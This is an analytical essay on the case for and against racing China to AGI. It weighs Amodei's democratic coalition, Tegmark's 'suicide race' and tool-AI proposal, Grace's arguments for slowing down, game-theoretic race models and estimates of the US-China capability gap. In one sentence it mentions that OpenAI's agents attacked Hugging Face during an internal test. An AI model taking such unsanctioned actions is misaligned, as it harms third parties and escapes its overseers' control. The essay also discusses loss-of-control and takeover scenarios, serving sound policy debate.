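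The paper describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the rest of the world runs on American AI, and Beijing has reasons to cooperate. In the bad one, Chinese models are a few months behind and slightly less capable, but China uses its models more effectively than America uses its own and sells cheap AI abroad. Anthropic's introduction to the paper says that China catches up and even overtakes America in this scenario, although the gap in model quality is close to the one Anthropic describes in 2026. The danger comes from how widely China uses and exports its AI, which an American lead in model quality would only partly solve.

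Anthropic says in a paper that the word "race" is misleading, because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good, and that it expects an ongoing contest for advantage. This sensible correction drops the hope of an eternal 1991, a permanent victory for democracies. But the same paper calls the contest for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute", and describes 2026 as a likely "breakaway opportunity". If the contest never ends, it is also unclear when the coalition would have enough of a lead to turn to anything else.

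The paper's safety argument is that if Chinese labs are close behind, companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A larger lead would relieve some of this pressure, but not the pressure that American companies put on one another, which would be just as strong if China had no AI industry.

Anthropic also supports talking to Chinese experts about safety, and thinks such talks have the best prospects when America is far ahead. It gives no evidence for that view, and a commenter on *The Hopium Wars* had listed whether a large lead helps as an open question in 2024. A country with a big lead has more leverage, and a country that is close behind may see less need for a deal. But a country that is far behind may suspect that the rules will keep it there.

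It considers two ways China might react to tighter controls, making its own chips and finding more efficient methods, and argues that neither would be enough. It doesn't consider the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect from a state that believes it is about to fall permanently behind. Neither scenario includes anyone losing control of an AI, which is a strange omission for a company whose founders started it because they thought that might happen.

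### A coalition with conditions

In his own essays, Amodei worries more about what the leaders would do with their lead. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, ahead of undemocratic countries that merely host large data centres. AI companies come fourth, which Amodei admits is awkward for him to say.

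He still wants to arm democracies with AI, but "carefully and within limits". He compares them to an immune system, which the body needs but which sometimes attacks it. Democracies have safeguards that stop their armies and spies from turning on citizens. Those safeguards work partly because repression takes many people, some of whom will refuse to take part, whereas a government with automated drones and surveillance would need very few.

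In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* made this concern a condition of membership in Amodei's coalition. Countries would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another, deny them to adversaries, and defend each other against hostile AI. They would also share the benefits, for example by aligning their rules for approving drugs.

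In the same essay, Amodei calls for binding safety tests. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain size for the risks that it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, that people could lose control of it, and that it could automate AI research in ways that worsen the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release. Amodei bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration and wants coalition members to coordinate their rules. He had held back from such proposals in earlier years because he thought nobody yet knew enough about the risks to write good rules.

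Amodei also complains that people treat AI as a matter of trade policy, with the aim of spreading America's "technology stack" around the world. He thinks it is far more serious, more like nuclear weapons. Yet a month earlier Anthropic had recommended promoting exports of American AI as one of three policies, and Chhabra had praised the Trump administration for doing so. These positions are compatible, since a country could export its AI for strategic reasons, but the emphasis changes with the audience. The article for the incoming administration, the testimony and the May paper talk about America winning or leading. The essays say much more about what a democracy might do wrong.

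Every version calls for tighter chip controls and treats China as the main rival. The June essay does not list "scaling quickly" among the coalition's tasks, and by September Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. His language about force has also softened, from "robust military superiority" to "mutual defense", although he still expects the coalition to contain and outcompete governments that remain committed to repression.

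The terms for China have changed most. In 2024, it would have had to stop competing. In June 2026, Amodei said that ideally the whole world would join the coalition, and that countries that are not natural allies could join if they met its standards. In principle, China could get American chips by meeting them. But the standards now cover how a government treats its own people, and the Chinese Communist Party would probably sooner give up a technological contest than its means of staying in power, so the revised offer, though more principled, is less likely to help in a negotiation with Beijing.

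### An arms race or a suicide race

Tegmark wrote *The Hopium Wars* against the 2024 version of the call for an alliance, but his main objection applies to every version. He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He thinks the race to build AGI is a suicide race because, in his view, the world is closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

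Two tables show the difference with illustrative numbers, since he gives none. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

An arms race, in which the builder keeps control of AGI:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A suicide race, in which nobody can control AGI:

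| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **US races** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country races. In the suicide race, a country never gains by racing, and it does better by holding back if the other country does too. That is why Tegmark told commenters he wasn't relying on a treaty. He thinks each government would stop its own companies from building uncontrollable AGI once it understood the second table, because no government wants to lose power to a machine.

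Several commenters pointed out that governments may not be sure which table applies. Suppose there is some chance that whoever builds AGI loses control of it. With these numbers, if China holds back, the United States should hold back too if that chance is above one in four. But if China races regardless, the United States does better to race unless loss of control is certain. It gets nothing if control fails, whoever built the AGI, but if control holds, it gets 2 by racing instead of 1 by holding back. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* similarly argued that a country confident its rival will race may rationally race as well, even if it thinks an AI takeover is highly likely.

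This is a serious problem for Tegmark's claim that self-interest is enough. His best answer, given elsewhere in the essay, is that two countries racing each other will both cut corners. If so, the risk depends on how many countries race. With the numbers above, the United States should stay out even when China races, as long as joining would more than halve the chance that anybody keeps control. The argument therefore requires only that competition make AGI much harder to control, not that control be impossible. Anthropic more or less concedes this when it warns about neck-and-neck races. Its solution is a lead so large that the race is no longer close, and the 2028 paper describes a race that stays close if America does nothing.

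The entente therefore depends on the race not staying close for long. If the controls work and China falls behind, the pressure to cut corners might well be lower than it would otherwise have been. If they only partly work, China will still be only a few months behind, and the coalition will have told everyone that everything is at stake.

### Tool AI

*The Hopium Wars* also proposes an alternative, "tool AI", which Tegmark defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. He wants countries to develop it as fast as they like, subject to safety standards, and thinks it could deliver almost everything people want from AI, including new medicines and safer roads. AGI would still have to wait for quantitative proof that people can control it, similar to what regulators already require in other industries. They accept a jet engine only if its failure rate is below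 0.0001% per hour, and a nuclear reactor only if the chance of a meltdown is below 0.0001% per year.

Tegmark says a wait of a couple of decades would be worth it. People who expect AGI to cure the diseases their parents are dying of will find this hard to accept, but it follows if the alternative is a substantial chance of losing everything.

Commenters raised a better objection, that Tegmark's argument depends mostly on how he defines "tool AI". The term usually means a system that answers questions and takes no actions of its own, but Tegmark includes anything controllable. His advice to build only tool AI therefore comes close to advice to build only safe AI, and it is hard to tell which systems are safe. This is easy enough for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but much harder for a general assistant that can write software, which is what customers are paying for. Tegmark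 replied that companies would bear the burden of proof, and that reasonable standards would probably ban completely unrestricted assistants while allowing more limited ones. That policy is coherent, but it would have kept most of the leading products of 2026 off the market, since nobody can reliably estimate their chance of escaping control.

Another commenter noted that a government could apply such standards to consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for its army. A third expected algorithms to keep improving even if every country stopped building large data centres, so that within about ten years a dangerous system could run on a home computer. He didn't think any government would impose the level of surveillance needed to prevent that. Both objections suggest that national self-interest would not be enough and that countries would need some way to check on each other, though neither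 shows that the standards are a bad idea.

By June 2026 Amodei had accepted part of this programme. Like Tegmark, he now wanted regulators to treat AI as they treat aircraft, and he included loss of control among the things they should test for. They still disagreed about when to test. Amodei wanted regulators to be able to block a model's release, whereas Tegmark says the standards for technology this dangerous should cover development too. The attack on Hugging Face supports Tegmark on this point, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test, to which a rule about releases wouldn't have applied.

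### Loss of control or permanent dictatorship

Noosphere89, the commenter who had identified the crux of the dispute, gave the best defence of the entente. Noosphere89 suspected that Amodei considers permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than an AI takeover, and guessed that he would put the probability of such rule at 50 to 75% if nobody intervened, though Amodei has given no such figure. Someone who believed that could think racing is worth the risks.

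Another reader of *The Hopium Wars* showed that the two sides might disagree about less than this suggests. An AI-powered dictatorship can only last if people keep control of AI. So the chance of permanent dictatorship is the chance that people keep control, multiplied by the chance of dictatorship if they do. Suppose two people both think that dictatorship is 60% likely if people keep control. One is 90% confident that people will keep control, so sees a 54% chance of dictatorship and a 10% chance of losing control. The other is only 20% confident, so sees a 12% chance of dictatorship and an 80% chance of losing control. They have the same opinion of the Chinese government and of human nature, but the first will probably support the entente and the second will want to stop.

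They might also disagree about how bad each outcome would be. In the arms-race table, the United States gets 1 if China wins and keeps control of its AI. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would mean a permanent global dictatorship, as bad as an AI takeover, would change that number to 0. If China is racing, that person should want America to race too, unless racing would make an accident certain. Someone who sees a Chinese victory as a serious setback that later generations could reverse would choose a higher number, and would support racing only if they believed it was fairly safe.

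Amodei thinks an AI-powered dictatorship would last because machines would obey orders that soldiers, police and informers sometimes refuse. AI that could read everybody's messages could also find opponents before they organised. This is a good argument that such a regime would be hard to overthrow from within. It doesn't show that China would impose one on the rest of the world, which also depends on whether an AI lead brings decisive military power.

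Tegmark replied that even someone who fears dictatorship far more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He said both countries could keep developing controllable AI, and nuclear weapons would still deter each from trying to conquer the other.

Stopping at tool AI addresses the fear of conquest better than the fear of repression. Face recognition, message scanning and armed drones can be controllable tools that serve specific goals, so they could pass Tegmark's test. A world that stopped at tool AI might still contain automated dictatorships. The entente doesn't prevent that either, because a lead of 12 to 24 months would mostly protect people outside China. Anthropic says China already uses AI to censor speech and repress people in Xinjiang, with models that are behind the American frontier, and Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the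 default outcome inside China.

The fear of dictatorship also applies to the democracies that would win the race. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most worrying group, and the entente would give them military superiority over everyone else. He added membership conditions in 2026 to try to address this, but the coalition's strongest member would be the hardest to expel.

The case for racing depends on what China would do if America held back, even for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as an AI takeover. Rating a Chinese victory at 0 affects only the outcomes in which China races. If China would hold back too, the threshold stays at one in four, and anyone who thinks the risk of losing control is higher than that should prefer that neither country build AGI. Supporters of the entente usually assume that China would race anyway, although Brookings' *Competing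 AI strategies for the US and China* describes China as pursuing a different approach to AI.

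## The argument that an existing race obliges responsible developers to lead

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both rely on an argument that neither of them sets out step by step. It has five premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI soon.
2. If we stopped, the others would carry on.
3. It matters a great deal who builds it first.
4. We are more careful than the others.
5. Being in front would let us act on that care.

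Therefore, we should be in front.

Amodei defends the first two near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. He writes, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He adds that if every company in the democracies stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody can enforce a deal. The most he hoped for in January 2026 was a "slight moderation", in which chip controls hold the autocracies back for a few years and give the democracies time to build more carefully. By September he wanted the industry to slow down, so he no longer holds the strongest form of this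 view.

### A company's race and a country's race

"We" can mean a company or a country, and Amodei switches between the two in consecutive sentences. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, complains about this habit in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thinks people dismiss slowing down because they consider only what their own group could do.

One version of the argument is that a safety-minded company should be at the frontier because a more reckless one would otherwise take its place. Grace attributes an early form of this worry to the blogger Scott Alexander, who feared that criticism of AI companies would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones. Another version is that a democracy should be at the frontier because a dictatorship would otherwise get there first.

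The argument's premises change depending on whether "we" means a lab or a country. If one lab stopped, its several close rivals would be almost unaffected, but its government could pass a law that stopped or slowed them all. Amodei himself says that a common legal framework could handle the race between companies inside democracies. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so none could do the same for the race between them.

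The national and company versions of the argument also give different reasons for caring who wins. The national version depends on the fear of dictatorship. That fear gives little reason to prefer one American company to another, so the company version has to rely almost entirely on the claim that the company is more careful than its rivals. Democracy doesn't ensure that a country's labs test their models well.

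Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the national argument for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who controls it, and some rival is racing or likely to race. A purely selfish country could accept all four without claiming to be careful. The moral argument for racing also requires that the world would be much better off if that particular country won.

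America's need for a lead over China is a weak reason for Anthropic in particular to be at the frontier. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would presumably still be ahead of their Chinese competitors.

### Technologies that societies held back

Grace's objection to the first premise applies even if AGI is as close as the insiders think, because she denies that people build everything they can. She lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that societies have held back over safety or ethical concerns. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists organised a moratorium on early recombinant DNA experiments, and the guidelines that followed ruled some of them out. Her list also includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and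 geoengineering.

Her best example is human genetic engineering. It could make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, even though governments never explicitly agreed not to. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

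The obvious reply is that none of these technologies offered what AI does. Genetically engineered children would take twenty years to grow up, whereas AI companies already earn billions of dollars and armies want their products. Grace wrote in December 2022, when much less money was at stake. Nuclear weapons, also on her list, are the closest military comparison, and nine countries have them.

Her examples are better evidence that people can slow a technology than that they can stop one, but that is enough to cast doubt on Amodei's claim that substantial slowing is untenable. She says people tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all, although even a couple of years would give researchers time to work and politicians time to change their minds.

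### Would the others carry on?

Amodei's rivals have given some reason to doubt that they would press ahead if a responsible developer slowed down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that after he called for pacing in September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. But voicing support commits a company to little, and a company could do so while hoping that everyone else slowed down first.

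Amodei gives decent reasons to think that China wouldn't stop just because America did, but they are weaker reasons to think that nothing could persuade it to. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Amodei's essay, asks how plausible it is that Amodei hasn't yet obtained evidence that would make China stop, and how he could find it. Today's models may not be dangerous enough to provide that evidence, and by the time a model is, it might be too late.

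Grace argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, because the United States would accept. She finds it odd that people who think advanced AI could destroy every country assume they can talk to only one of them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They think no real rival is like that. China's intentions, and how American behaviour affects them, are questions of evidence, and the fact that AI is valuable doesn't by itself show that China will race regardless.

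### Who is first and who is careful

Grace argues that if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the intentions of the people who build it are a very small factor "so long as they still turn the machines on." She also asks whether, if they can control it, a foreign project would really use it so much worse than a domestic one. She has an imaginary friend reply that the rivals might be more foolish and might use the technology to make some crude version of their values permanent. The friend adds that even if survival is unlikely, the whole future depends on who is in charge in the cases where people do survive.

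Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether coming first would bring so much power. If AI capability were measured in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, in which case a small lead would gain it little. An intelligence explosion could open a much bigger gap, but they think, as Katzke and Futerman do, that the leader would be most likely to lose control of its AI during one.

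Any developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and good intentions don't always last. OpenAI promised its superalignment team, where Aschenbrenner worked, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, didn't keep the promise.

Some developers are more careful than others. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A frontier made up only of such people would be bad, but a careful lab does not remove them by joining it. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which several developers judge for themselves what is safe and the least cautious one may determine what happens to everybody.

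Some experimental evidence supports the idea that being ahead makes it easier to be careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants competed in a game in which unsafe development was faster, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose it. Participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The result may not carry over to governments, but if it does, it supports both sides of the dispute, because overtaking a rival could make the new leader more careful and the rival more reckless.

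### When racing beats stopping alone

Suppose a government must choose between racing and stopping alone, and wants only to avoid catastrophe, meaning loss of control, permanent dictatorship or anything as bad. Let r be the probability of catastrophe if it races. If it stops, catastrophe happens only if the rival continues (probability q) and the rival's project then ends in catastrophe (probability s). Racing is better only if r is less than q × s.

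The numbers below are illustrative, not anybody's estimates.

| r (we race) | q (rival continues) | s (rival's project ends badly) | q × s (we stop alone) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Race |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | Stop |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.873 | Stop |

In the first row, the government thinks its rival is twice as likely as itself to cause a catastrophe, and is almost sure that the rival will continue. Racing cuts the risk from 45% to 25%. In the second row, only its belief about whether the rival would continue has changed, and now it should stop. The better choice switches from racing to stopping when q, the probability that the rival would continue, falls below 0.5.

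The third row represents someone who thinks doom is nearly certain no matter who builds superintelligence. This person should want to stop, even though the rival will probably continue and is slightly more dangerous.

If the rival is certain to continue, the risk from stopping alone in the third row rises to 97%, compared with 95% for racing, so the inequality narrowly favours racing. People with these beliefs usually still reject the argument, with good reason. If the danger comes from the technology and not from who builds it, then r equals s, and r can't be less than q × s because q can't be more than 1. Even if the builder matters a little, racing can't reduce the risk by more than 1 − r, which is five percentage points here. Such a small benefit disappears if a second racer makes the first one hurry. Racing may also bring the catastrophe forward by several years, and everyone who would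 have been alive in those years would lose them.

Nobody can tell a 95% risk from a 97% risk. If they could, a supporter of racing could make the strong reply that raising the chance of survival from 3% to 5% is an improvement of two-thirds.

Counting only misaligned AI can also make r too small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing to increase other dangers, including preventive war, misuse of an obedient AGI by whoever controls it, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual, unintended transfer of power to machines.

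Grace, whose essay also describes a "suicide race", reaches a similar result with a game. In her version with uncertain doom, a player loses 1 unit by building AI. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, but if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose 10 instead. A player who builds alone can expect to lose 1, because the chances of gaining and losing 10 cancel out. If both build, each can expect to lose 6. A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10 either way. So each player wants to do whatever the other does.

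With the same payoffs, if the chance of doom is below 45%, a player should build regardless of what the other does, as in an ordinary arms race. If it is above 90%, a player should not build, even if the other certainly will. Grace made up the payoffs, so these thresholds don't apply to the real world, but they show that a rival's determination to race is not always a reason to join in.

### Stopping together

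The inequality compares racing with stopping alone, whereas the halt advocates want a stop that binds both sides, with inspections.

If inspections leave a 10% chance that the rival cheats and builds superintelligence anyway, the risk under a mutual halt is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, using the numbers in the first row of the table. Racing carries a 25% risk and stopping alone a 45% risk. A mutual halt, which the inequality leaves out, is therefore the best choice even for someone who is right to prefer racing to stopping alone. For the pessimist in the third row, it would reduce the risk from about 90% to about 10%, which is why pessimists care so much more about a treaty than about who is ahead.

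But the halt must be achievable. Suppose a failed attempt would waste time and raise the risk from the later race from 25% to 30%. Then trying is worthwhile only if it has more than a one in five chance of success. When Amodei writes that nobody could enforce an agreement, he implies that the chance is much lower. He may be right, but he would need to defend that claim about diplomacy and inspection separately from the claim that China wouldn't stop by itself.

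The halt must also last, or at least achieve something while it is in place. Cheating would become easier as better algorithms reduced the hardware needed for superintelligence. Researchers may need to study powerful models to learn how to control them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as one of the main arguments for racing, because a halt might then postpone the danger without reducing it. The inequality also leaves out what would be lost by waiting longer for AGI's benefits.

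A developer has choices besides racing and stopping. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which each competitor divides its effort between making AI safe and making it capable. One of her examples uses assumptions that seem to favor racing. Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival is racing as hard as it can, and the rival is more likely to misuse a victory. The example also assumes that half the benefit of one side's safety work goes to the other. The best strategy in this case is to work entirely on safety, even though this reduces the chance of coming first from 50% to zero, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than winning.

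Grace says that the model probably isn't very good and that the answer depends on many uncertain numbers. But her example shows that the conclusion could be false even if all five premises were roughly true.

### Racing to the Precipice

The chance of catastrophe in these calculations is an assumption, but the real chance depends partly on how hard the competitors push each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of this effect.

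Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, but when µ is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners on safety.

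A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose n teams have all chosen the same safety level and one of them lowers its own by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering its safety level only makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when the safety level is µ/(en). If that figure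 is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

The report also gives formulas for teams that know their own capabilities and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely. Having more teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. Most surprisingly, teams take fewer precautions when they know more, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skip some.

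The teams in this model are equally conscientious and differ only in ability, but competition leads them to neglect safety. A lab that relies on its own good character is therefore assuming it can resist the incentives that determine how teams behave in the model. It might be able to, but its promises are poor evidence that it will.

The model partly supports the premise that being in front allows care. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A bigger lead therefore allows more safety, but a lead of 0.5 gives complete safety at e = 0.5 and only half as much at e = 1. The more strongly a leader believes that a rival's victory would be a disaster, the less safety it gets from the same lead, so the premise that it matters who wins weakens the premise that being in front allows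 care.

The effect of extra teams is a problem for the company version of the argument, because founding a safer lab adds a competitor. The new lab helps only if its better conduct makes up for the extra competitive pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a later model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry's resources among more developers also shifts them towards speed.

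Armstrong and colleagues greatly simplify the race. They assume that any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to risk losing, which people who expect doom would deny. They also assume that each team decides only once how cautious to be, so none can slow down because a rival has.

Fudenberg and Koh allow for this. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced AI gets ahead of what that research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Only racing is stable if the risk is low, only pacing is stable if it is high, and either can be stable in between, much like the middle range of Grace's game. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm with a lead goes a certain distance beyond what is safe, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. It waits out of self-interest,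 so it needn't be more virtuous than its rival. Fudenberg and Koh have companies in mind but think the results might apply to the United States and China.

They also find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Their firms can react to what they learn, by slowing down when the other does and speeding up when it cheats, unlike the firms in *Racing to the Precipice*, where information is dangerous. It would therefore be a mistake to treat that paper as an argument against inspections. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition in which each holds out for the other to stop first.

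## Whether China is racing to build AGI

Whether racing beats stopping alone depends heavily on how likely the rival is to carry on, and the insiders' rival is China. People who say that China is racing can mean at least three different things:

- **A commercial race.** Chinese companies are competing to match the best American models.
- **An industrial race.** The Chinese state wants the country to lead the world in AI as an industry.
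- **A superweapon race.** The Chinese state is running a programme to reach superintelligence first, because it expects the winner to dominate everybody else.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on China racing to build superintelligence as a superweapon. He forecasts a Chinese state effort, and his case against treaties assumes that Beijing wants superintelligence badly enough to cheat. Amodei's argument does not depend on such a race. If Chinese companies get close to the frontier and the Communist Party can take whatever they build, the Party could end up with powerful AI without ever having planned to.

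A commercial race doesn't support Amodei's claim that authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies stopped, because Beijing can restrain its own companies. In an industrial race, Beijing would be reluctant to give up profitable AI but might still give up superintelligence. A joint stop looks close to hopeless only if the race is for a superweapon.

### How far behind the Chinese companies are

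The evidence for a commercial race is strong. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

The main estimates of the gap come from the research institute Epoch AI; the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; and CAISI, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run.

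| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the American frontier since 2023, on a general capabilities index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, on the same index | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed models, on hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
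| CAISI, via Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American models, on a general measure | About 8 months |

Only Epoch's seven-month figure compares the two countries over several years. Its four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, so it would overstate China's lag if Chinese labs kept their best models private. American labs hold models back too, which has the opposite effect.

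The lag also depends on the test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. UK AISI gave the same model 70 short hacking tasks and found it comparable to an American model released five months earlier. It did worse in a simulated attack on a corporate network, whose 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. It also doesn't know whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

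In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios responded with an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model beat the best from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. But British and American government testers found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests used 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs code inside Chrome. The leading American models averaged about 76% on it, while Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

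The gap between American and Chinese models is harder to interpret when measured in test scores than in time. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). If most models score close to the maximum on a test, a difference of a few points can represent many months of work.

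On Epoch's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, though Chinese companies have followed quickly. Anthropic says they stay close through talent, loopholes in the chip controls, and distillation from American models. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic claims, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, and stopping American development would slow China down too. Chinese labs have plenty of talent and would still make progress, but Anthropic cannot easily claim both that they depend on copying and that they would keep the same pace with nothing new to copy.

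### Chips and money

Anthropic says that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These figures come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire multiplied the performance of each chip on the two companies' published roadmaps by the number he expected them to make. Both figures come from his "aggressive" scenario, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and two million in 2026. In his median scenario, the figure falls to 1% by 2027.

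Epoch AI reached a similar answer by a different method. It estimated how much high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, Huawei could make, stockpile or smuggle. It expects Huawei to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal on paper to 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100s, and Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's total would be a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extreme. Epoch also thinks Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, so McGuire's aggressive assumption for that year now looks about right. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems "is a fact".

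Huawei's output understates China's computing power, because Chinese companies also smuggle American chips and rent others abroad. Anthropic reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asia. The American government's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 could matter more. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

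A national ratio is also a poor guide to what a determined government could do by putting its chips in one place. In late 2025 the largest data centre in the world held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. On paper, Huawei's entire output for 2026 would be three times that. In practice it would be worth much less, because Huawei's software is worse and about half the chips are designed for running models, not training them. Still, if Beijing wanted a crash programme, it could probably assemble one very large cluster.

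There is no sign that China is racing to build AGI. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). If the Chinese government believed that building the first superintelligence would be decisive, it would have good reason to pool those chips instead of letting competing shopping, video and messaging companies split them.

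China's spending on AI also doesn't look like a crash programme, though this is weaker evidence that it isn't racing. In late 2025, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and McGuire cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio will reach nine by 2027. He thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get the chips. If so, the low spending reflects China's limits rather than its intentions. Executives at Chinese labs say much the same. DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, and Anthropic quotes a Chinese cloud executive who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge."

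### What the Chinese government wants

There is good evidence that the Chinese government is running an industrial race. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, some of it in chip programmes that began years before the American export controls. The government's "AI+" initiative aims to spread the use of AI across the economy and the state, with a particular focus on "embodied intelligence", which includes robots. In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the country's main AI conference for the first time.

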